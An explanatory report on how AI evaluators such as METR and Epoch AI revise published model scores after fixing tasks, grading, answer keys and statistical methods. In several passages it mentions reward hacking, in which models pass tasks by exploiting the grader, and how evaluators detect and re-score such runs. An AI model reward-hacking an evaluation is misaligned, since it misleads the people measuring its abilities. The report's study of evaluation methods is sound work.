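# How AI evaluators revise published model scores after changing their methods

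## How a published model score is made, and what it means to revise one

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models and publish scores for them. Readers use the scores to compare models and to estimate how fast AI is improving, and many developers have committed to choosing safeguards for their most advanced models partly on the basis of such measurements. Evaluators also change their methods by replacing faulty tasks, correcting grading errors, giving models better tools or adopting a different statistical formula. These changes can alter the published score of a model that has not itself changed, and such a change in score is called a revision.

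METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models and develops Inspect, a widely used open-source framework for evaluations. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI trends and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

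### From tasks to a headline number

METR's best-known score is the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and described each step in calculating it.

The evaluator first assembles a task suite, the fixed set of tasks on which it tests models. METR's original suite held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying the shell script among four files, takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies, about eight hours' work. METR had professionals attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, which gives very slow attempts less weight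 than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead. An evaluator can later add tasks, repair or drop faulty ones, and correct the human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did all of this and enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator puts it inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. Most models in the original study had a simple scaffold with Python and Bash commands. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle with tools, and METR gave them a slightly different scaffold. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). A better scaffold or a larger budget can turn failures into successes without any change to the model, as with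 AISI's token budgets.

Evaluators repeat each task because a model may pass it on one attempt and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current figures, describes six runs per task, or about 1,000 in all for one model. Evaluators can also change the number of runs, though this mainly affects how noisy the score is.

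A program then gives each run a score between 0 and 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a passing threshold. On the research-engineering tasks of RE-Bench, one part of the suite, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to re-score them. An evaluator can later change any of these decisions, for example by moving a threshold or deciding that a whole class of runs should not have passed. It may also find errors in the answer key, as Epoch AI did in its audit of FrontierMath.

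The pass rates go into a statistical model. For each AI model, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so the curve predicts success half the time. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen similar puzzles counts as four tasks.

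Suppose, using invented figures, that a model passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. METR's formula is equivalent to setting the odds equal to (h/t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and t is the task length. Both results fit h = 60 minutes and β = 1, since 60/15 = 4 and 60/240 = 1/4, so the 50% horizon is one hour. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, that is 60 × 1/4, or 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated similar horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with 59 minutes for 50% success and around 15 minutes for 80%.

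If the evaluator then discovers that half of the passes on the four-hour tasks were reward hacks, the pass rate there drops to 10% and the odds to 1 to 9. The best-fitting slope rises to about 1.29, and the 50% horizon falls from 60 minutes to about 44. Changing one in ten of the long-task runs from pass to fail has cut the headline number by more than a quarter. The 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes in this example because the data contain only two task lengths. In a full suite it would usually move too, because the same two parameters determine the whole curve.

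Correcting the human times has a simpler effect. If every task takes people twice as long as the evaluator recorded, every horizon doubles, because the curve depends only on the ratio of h to t.

Other organisations then copy the headline number. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR and describes the original procedure, which used around eight runs per task and METR's basic scaffold. METR's own page describes six runs and a choice among several scaffolds. Anyone who combines figures from different sources therefore needs to know which version of the method produced each one.

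### Confidence intervals and the trend line

METR's suite of 170 tasks is a sample of the many it might have chosen, and a different sample would give a different horizon. METR estimates how much the horizon would vary by bootstrapping, or resampling its own data. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It fits the curve to the resulting data, records the horizon, and repeats the process thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

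These intervals are wide. METR first estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which it tested in late 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note that METR published, one of the paper's main authors admitted they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks, and METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, suggest why. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would add little information about the tasks it always passes or always fails, but a different selection of tasks could shift the horizon a good deal.

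Resampling does not account for every source of error. METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, although by METR's estimate a single person's time often differs from the task's true length by a factor of two or three. They also assume that the grading and the shape of the curve are correct. A correction to any of these could move a score outside its old interval. The interval also allows for an entirely new sample of tasks, but a revised suite usually keeps most of the old ones. METR points out this overlap in *Time Horizon 1.1*. A new score can therefore fall inside the old interval even though it has moved further than chance would explain.

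To estimate a rate of progress from individual scores, METR plots the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the line's slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year, with a range of 2.8-fold to 4.4-fold across the interval.

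The slope of the trend line is less sensitive to revision than the individual points are. If a revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the whole line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same. The doubling time changes only when the horizons of early and late models change by different proportions. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all the horizons together.

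An independent reanalysis partly supports them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task times. This raised horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still alter the doubling time, but lacked the data to test this.

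### Changes that resemble revisions

METR's public log of updates runs from March 2025 to May 2026, and nearly all of its entries add new models. Adding a model can change the doubling time, because the line is fitted to one more point, but it doesn't change any earlier score. The entry for 3 March 2026 instead records that METR corrected a statistical mistake, which changed scores it had already published.

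Model names can also mislead, because developers sometimes release a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of a model) under the old name. Under its original method, METR gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version 8.5 minutes. If METR had called both "GPT-4", the second figure would have looked like a revision of the first. METR avoids this confusion by putting version numbers in its tables, and in May 2026 it listed one Anthropic model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

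A developer's own figure can also differ from an outside tester's when neither has revised anything. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from a general capability index, not taken from METR's own tests of the models, and the company figures cover messier work. The gap matters for predicting real work from benchmarks, but it isn't evidence about revisions, because no evaluator had changed its method.

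### Ways to recompute old scores

After changing its method, an evaluator has to decide what to do about the models it has already tested. If only the grading was wrong, it can regrade by applying the corrected grader to the stored answers. This requires complete records, and staff time if people must judge doubtful runs. It doesn't require access to the model, so an evaluator can regrade a model that its developer has withdrawn. Regrading does not work when the instructions for a task have changed or when models now get a larger token budget, because the stored answers were produced under the old conditions.

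A refit applies a new statistical model to the same recorded results. It takes little computation, though reproducing METR's full analysis still requires roughly 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the confidence intervals. METR's March 2026 correction was only a refit. It removed a penalty that had made the fitted curves too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can recompute its scores. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. An outsider's result is a competing estimate that becomes a revision only if the evaluator adopts it.

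New tasks, a new scaffold or a larger token budget require a re-run, in which the evaluator tests the old model again under the new method. This is the expensive option because the evaluator has to pay for computing again. The evaluator also has to get the old model working with the new software, and METR expects an evaluation to take at least one to two weeks. A re-run also introduces new random variation, so part of any change in the score is due to chance.

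A withdrawn model cannot be re-run. When Kwa and colleagues did their first study, OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest available substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the release dates of the originals. In January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored. Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR skipped others because they had been far behind the best models of their day and would hardly have affected the trend.

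When some old scores are missing under the new method, an evaluator can draw a stitched series, a trend line that joins old-method scores for some models to new-method scores for others. METR did this in January 2026, keeping its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Stitching takes almost no extra work, but it can make a change of method look like a change in ability. If the new method gives horizons 30% lower for the same model, the first model after the join looks 30% weaker than it should.

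A bridge test measures that difference directly by running the same models under both methods. METR, for example, ran five models on its old tasks in both Inspect and Vivaria, its earlier in-house software. Evaluators need to plan for a bridge test because they can run it only while the old models and the old software are both still available.

The pressure to change methods has grown as models have improved. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks were left that the best models could not do. METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable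 Tasks* (2026).

| Evaluator | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| METR | January 2026 | Larger, repaired task suite; move from Vivaria to Inspect |
| METR | March 2026 | Statistical model, with the mistaken penalty removed |
| METR | November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Answer keys and problems in FrontierMath |
| AISI | 2026 | Token budgets |

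## Expanding and repairing the task suite: METR's time horizons

METR made its first large revision on 29 January 2026, when it replaced Time Horizon 1.0, the series it had begun in March 2025, with Time Horizon 1.1. It was running out of long tasks. Most of the 170 tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR explained in its progress report for February, and only 14 took eight hours or more.

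### Which tasks changed, and why

METR removed 15 tasks, added 73, and altered 53 of those it kept. The other 102 tasks it kept did not change, and they make up less than half of the new total of 228. Of the altered tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both.

METR says the tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or weaknesses that made them easy to reward-hack. A confusing description can make a capable model fail, while a model can pass an exploitable task without doing the work. Scoring errors can raise or lower a score. Fixing these tasks could therefore raise one model's horizon and lower another's.

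Faulty tasks also distort the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. A weak model would fail an eight-hour task whether or not it was broken, but a broken task may be one of a strong model's very few failures. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) described an extreme case in which faulty tasks keep every model's pass rate at or below 98%, so the estimated 99% horizon is zero for all of them, however capable they are.

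All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that had supplied part of the original suite. METR left them out of its first study and added them after they passed its quality checks. It had no strict rule for matching their difficulty to that of the existing tasks.

The additions raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these that METR had timed with people fell from six to five. For the other 26, METR relied on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lacked a valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded. The share was about 12% in the original suite.

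Errors in these estimates could affect the trend as well as individual scores. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error confined to the longest tasks would change the slope of the trend, because it would shift the newest models' horizons but barely change GPT-4's.

### How the horizons moved

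METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had scored. It also switched to different evaluation software at the same time, but found in its own tests that the switch explains only a small share of the changes in time horizons. METR listed both old and new horizons for seven models, shown here in minutes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
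| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Time horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons of only a few minutes, which shrank by at least a third, and one by more than half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour hardly changed, and the horizon of every later model in the table increased.

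The change of tasks seems to have caused most of this pattern. METR ran three models on both suites using Vivaria, its old software, so only the tasks differed, apart from random variation. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116.

GPT-4's large percentage losses may reflect only slight differences in measured ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model that can do four-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do 15-minute ones. The time horizon of the November version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which is entirely within this range.

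Adding more long tasks made the strongest models' scores more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals by 14%.

METR mainly re-ran leading models. Of the 14 it chose, 11 had been the best available when they came out, compared with 17 of the original 33. Leaving out weaker models should have little effect on the trend, but readers can't follow the gap between the leading models and the rest from the old series into the new one.

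The loss of early leading models matters more for the trend, because so few remain that each has a large influence on the slope. METR had no new scores for any model from before 2023, and it nearly lost two more, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4. It ran both on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models, but had to use the old software.

### How the doubling times moved

METR calculated the doubling time over three periods. The last column below converts each result into growth per year.

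| Leading models released | Doubling time, 1.0 (days) | Doubling time, 1.1 (days) | Growth per year, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5, stitched | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 10-fold, 17-fold |

METR described progress since 2023 as "20% more rapid" under the new version, which understates the speedup. The doubling time fell by about 21%, so the new trend has about 26% more doublings per year than the old one (1/0.79 ≈ 1.26).

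The change in doubling time does not seem to come from the slightly different sets of models used for METR's old and new trend lines since 2023. For the seven models in the first table, which have both old and new scores, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old scores and 138 with the new. That is also a fall of 21%.

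Most of the fall in this check comes from GPT-4. Replacing only its two scores, and keeping the old ones for the other five models, cuts the doubling time from 174 days to 146. Equal percentage changes count equally in the trend line, so a loss of two to five minutes for models from 2023 can affect it more than a gain of over an hour for GPT-5. If Nguyen and Fithian are right that horizons in this range are poor measures of ability, much of the apparent acceleration comes from the least informative part of the scale.

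GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, however. The trend since 2024 excludes both GPT-4 versions in the table, and its doubling time still fell by 19%. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, near the start of that period, and its estimated time horizon also fell with the new tasks, while those of later models rose.

The doubling time since 2019 appears unchanged, but METR could calculate the new figure only by including the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The points also fit a straight line slightly less well than before, because the new scores make growth after 2023 steeper but leave earlier growth unchanged.

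Retesting the three earliest models might have changed this result. If their horizons had fallen as GPT-4's did, the line would have started lower and risen more steeply, giving a doubling time shorter than 196 days. But their horizons might also have stayed the same, because such weak models succeed mainly on very short tasks. Many of those tasks come from a separate set called SWAA, which METR did not expand.

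The choice of period affects forecasts even more than the revision does. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extending that to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours with the new doubling time since 2019, 45 hours with that since 2023, and 124 hours with that since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described facing this choice when forecasting in mid-January. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

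### Why the old confidence intervals offer little reassurance

METR reported that the new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals. The November version of GPT-4 is an exception, with a new horizon of 3.6 minutes, below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. The new doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, and the old estimate of 165 days is outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days.

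The old intervals are also too lenient a test. They allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one. A rough calculation, assuming every task counts equally and results on different tasks are independent, shows the effect of this overlap. If the two suites had no tasks in common, the old and new scores would typically differ by about 1.3 times the standard error of the old score (the typical size of its random error). With 155 tasks in common, the typical difference is about 0.6 standard errors, or 0.9 if the 53 altered tasks count as new. Random variation between runs would add a little to the last two figures.

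On a logarithmic scale, GPT-5's time horizon rose by about 1.2 times its old standard error, which could still be due to chance. The time horizon of the November version of GPT-4 fell by about 2.4 times its old standard error, far more than chance alone should produce between two such similar task suites.

METR similarly thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflected a slightly different rate of growth. It attributed the difference to having updated its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria. It still considered the new suite an improvement and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

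Time Horizon 1.1 repaired faulty scoring programs, which brings scores closer to what METR originally set out to measure, but it also added tasks with a different mix of difficulty, which changes what the scores measure. Horizons calculated from only the 155 retained tasks would have helped separate the two effects, but METR did not include them in its announcement.

The right mix of tasks is also hard to define. In its January note, METR acknowledged that it had never very precisely defined the population of tasks it was sampling from, and that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could produce quite different trends. For instance, its HCAST-style tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR could reasonably continue the original series with either longer solo tasks or group projects.

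The subject matter of the tasks can also affect a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, suggests that an Anthropic model's low pass rate on two- to four-hour tasks might reflect the company's reluctance to train it on cybersecurity. If so, replacing some of the cybersecurity tasks of that length with ordinary programming tasks would raise the model's horizon without changing its abilities.

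The essay goes too far when it also claims that the shape of METR's curve almost guarantees a continuing exponential trend whenever a new model solves one more task. The curve helps determine how much one more success adds to a horizon, but it doesn't affect how soon the next model arrives. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR's fit for each model doesn't use release dates, so the steady growth over time is a finding from the data.

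### The 16-hour ceiling and the November suite

The larger suite was soon too easy. On 20 February 2026, three weeks after introducing it, METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, Cotra, who works at METR, gave the model's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was about 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had on the original suite, so the precision gained from the extra tasks did not extend to the new model.

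The estimates become unstable for very strong models because they fail too few tasks to locate the 50% point precisely. Suppose that all 31 long tasks took 12 hours and that the slope β stayed at 1. One more pass would raise the horizon from 12.8 to 14.6 hours for a model that had passed 16 tasks, but from 112 to 174 hours for a model that had passed 28. For the stronger model, a single faulty task or disputed case of reward hacking could therefore change the score by more than half.

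On 8 May, 14 weeks after introducing the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current horizons, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR added no further models to the page's plot and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. It kept the original series available beside the newer one, so readers could still look up the horizons it had first published.

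For the next few months METR assessed the strongest models in other ways. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a rough upper limit to the model's abilities. It could not find one, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff.

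The 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced a successor to the January suite, with much longer tasks that raised the maximum time horizon it could measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the suite's reliance on estimates has grown since January.

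METR also broadened the kinds of work it tests. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. No model produced an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful. METR reported in the same update that models had improved rapidly on work that a computer can check, so a model's apparent ability can depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

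Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal reports new horizons for the models that METR scored in January, so the November figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024 and shorter than its 131 days for models since 2023. Without a common starting date and a set of models tested on both suites, this comparison can't show whether the pace of progress changed or METR's tasks changed in difficulty.

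## Correcting wrong answer keys and deciding which runs count as successes

METR's January revision mostly changed the tasks models were given. An evaluator can also regrade the answers, either because a question or its answer key was wrong or because a model passed by breaking the rules. Epoch AI corrected hundreds of grades in 2026 when it fixed errors in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

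Epoch AI sorted 300 FrontierMath problems by difficulty into Tiers 1–3 and later added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4. It made 12 of the problems public and bases its scores on the rest, 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The grader runs this program and awards one point or none. It ignores the reasoning, so a model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the answer key is wrong.

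### From a few errors to 42% of problems

Epoch AI at first believed that few problems were faulty. Early checks of random samples found errors in about 5%, which The Decoder likened to the rate in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. One early review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, but with a sample that small, the true rate of wrong answers could be as high as 19%. If the missing assumptions made those six problems unanswerable, they and the two wrong answers would bring the faulty share of the sample to as much as 23%.

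Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) uses an error rate of 10% for FrontierMath problems to be cautious. The estimate from the original release was 7%, and by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

On 23 January 2026 Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One problem had a faulty grader. Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had solved it, so the fix improved OpenAI's results relative to other developers'.

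The other problem had a faulty statement. Regrading couldn't help because models had been answering the wrong question, so Epoch AI re-ran just this problem for every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting solved the corrected version. GPT-5.2 failed it at the more thorough "xhigh" setting, which shows how much a single attempt depends on luck. Each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points, so the two fixes could add about four points to a score.

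Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of one public problem. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written and received no credit for it. Epoch AI did not change those scores because it uses the public problems only as illustrations.

### The bias from re-running only high scorers

Re-running only the models above 10% saves money and, for one problem, has little effect on scores. A model below that threshold solves fewer than one Tier 4 problem in ten, so a new attempt would add less than 0.2 points to its score on average. But the error always disadvantages models below the threshold, because repairing a problem that no model could pass can only raise scores, and those models were not re-run. The threshold also compounds luck, since a model that happened to solve five of the 48 problems got another attempt, while an equally able model that solved four did not.

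Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, so Epoch AI probably didn't re-run it, even though it was Anthropic's leading model at the time.

The bias grows with the number of repairs. In an invented example, 12 of 41 problems have wrong keys, and a strong model can solve 50% of the problems while a weak one can solve 12%. The wrong keys reduce their scores to about 35% and 8.5%. If the evaluator then re-runs only models that scored above 10%, the strong model's score rises to 50% and the weak one's stays at 8.5%. The strong model now appears to solve almost six times as many problems as the weak one, when it really solves about four times as many. Weaker models also tend to be older, so re-running only the higher-scoring models exaggerates progress over time.

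### Version 2

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a full human review.

Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and five removals for Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrections and seven removals for Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42% (43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4). That is six times the original estimate of 7%, and well above the third of problems that the AI-assisted review had flagged a month earlier.

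Digital Applied suggests that the errors lasted so long because the problems are at the edge of human expertise, where reviewers can miss a small mistake in an answer. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking an answer independently is slow.

Using AI to find errors could make the corrected scores slightly too high. If the review concentrated on problems where strong models disagreed with the key, it would have found keys that reject right answers more easily than keys that accept wrong ones.

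Epoch AI also retested at least some older models. It started new runs of Gemini 3 Flash on 11 June and GPT-5 Pro on 12 June, according to run dates from its data reproduced in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The models scored 17.1% and 19.5% on the corrected Tier 4.

All scores rose while rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

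### How wrong keys cap a score

A simple formula explains why scores can rise so much without changing the rankings. Let a be the share of problems that a model can solve and w the share whose keys reject the right answer. If the faulty problems are as difficult as the others, then

published score = a(1 − w).

If a fraction w of the answer keys is wrong, no model can score above 1 − w. When w is 42%, the maximum score is 58%. Correcting the keys raises the score of a model that can solve 20% of the problems from 11.6% to 20%, a gain of 8.4 points. It raises the score of a model that can solve 90% from 52.2% to 90%, a gain of 37.8 points. Both scores rise by the same factor of about 1.7, so the ranking does not change.

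Wrong keys also make the best models look more alike than they are. Suppose one model can solve 85% of problems and another 95%. The second fails a third as many problems as the first, but their published scores would be 49% and 55%. Random variation between runs could easily hide that six-point gap.

Three systems can be compared across both versions. The version 1 scores for GPT-5.5 Pro come from parse.bot's *epoch.ai API*, a service that copies Epoch AI's leaderboard. The other scores come from Digital Applied, which took its version 2 figures from LM Council, an outside leaderboard. Figures after ± are standard errors. The last column is the version 1 score divided by the share of problems that needed no correction, which predicts the effect of the wrong keys alone.

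| System | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 | Predicted version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% ± 2.9 | 87.7% ± 1.9 | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% ± 7.1 | 78.0% ± 6.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% ± 7.1 | 57% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% | 75.6% ± 6.7 | 77% |

The formula works well in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 52.4% was close to the ceiling of about 57%, although it made the model appear to have failed almost half the problems.

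Corrections can't account for all of GPT-5.5 Pro's gain on Tier 4. The model solved 19 of the 48 problems in version 1. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems, so solving all of those as well would have brought it to 31, but it solved 32 of the 41 private problems in version 2. The rest of the gain may come from the reasoning setting, which was "high" in the version 1 run and "xhigh" in the version 2 run, or from chance variation between runs.

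Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain on Tier 4 to the corrected problems. This is plausible because the formula accounts for 22 of the 37 points. The other 15 points could be due to chance or to the corrected problems being easier than average.

The ranking of these three systems changed slightly. Google's co-mathematician led GPT-5.5 Pro by eight points on the old Tier 4 and trailed it by about two on the new one. Both gaps are small compared with the standard errors. The old comparison was also unfair, because Google's system ran without the computing limits that applied to the others in version 1.

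Mixing scores from the two versions causes much larger ranking errors. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th on Tier 4 using its old score of 39.6%, although almost all the other scores in the table are from version 2. With its version 2 score of 78%, it would tie for seventh.

Later results suggest that few wrong keys remain in Tier 4. LLM Reference lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, which would have been impossible under version 1. A wrong key would have cost the model a point unless the model gave the same wrong answer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, which makes its models' results weaker evidence. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%.

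### Retesting an earlier claim about the limits of models

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of that time could solve with many attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and the last added only 1.5 points.

Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. By extrapolating the gains from further attempts, it estimated that the models' combined score would level off below 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for these models.

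The corrections suggest that models may instead have stopped improving with more attempts because they had almost run out of problems with correct keys. Epoch AI later found that 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57.3%, needed no change, which is almost exactly the share that models had solved. If every right answer to a problem with a faulty key was marked wrong, models had already solved at least 96% of the sound problems in the private set by October 2025.

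Some models may have passed faulty problems, for example by guessing the intended question. If so, they had solved fewer of the sound ones. But GPT-5.5 Pro's rise from 52.4% to 87.7% suggests that most of the faults blocked right answers.

As a check on its estimate, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and none succeeded. It took this as evidence that more attempts would not help much. But a wrong answer key would reject the right answer on every attempt, so the result does not show whether the problems were too hard for GPT-5 or were marked incorrectly.

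The claim was right about scores on version 1, where even a perfect model would probably have stayed below 70%, but it was probably wrong about what the models could do. Dividing GPT-5's 46% by the share of sound problems gives about 80%, though this covers only one model and assumes the faulty problems were no harder than the others. A direct test would run the 2025 models many times on version 2, since the 87% scores in June 2026 came from newer models.

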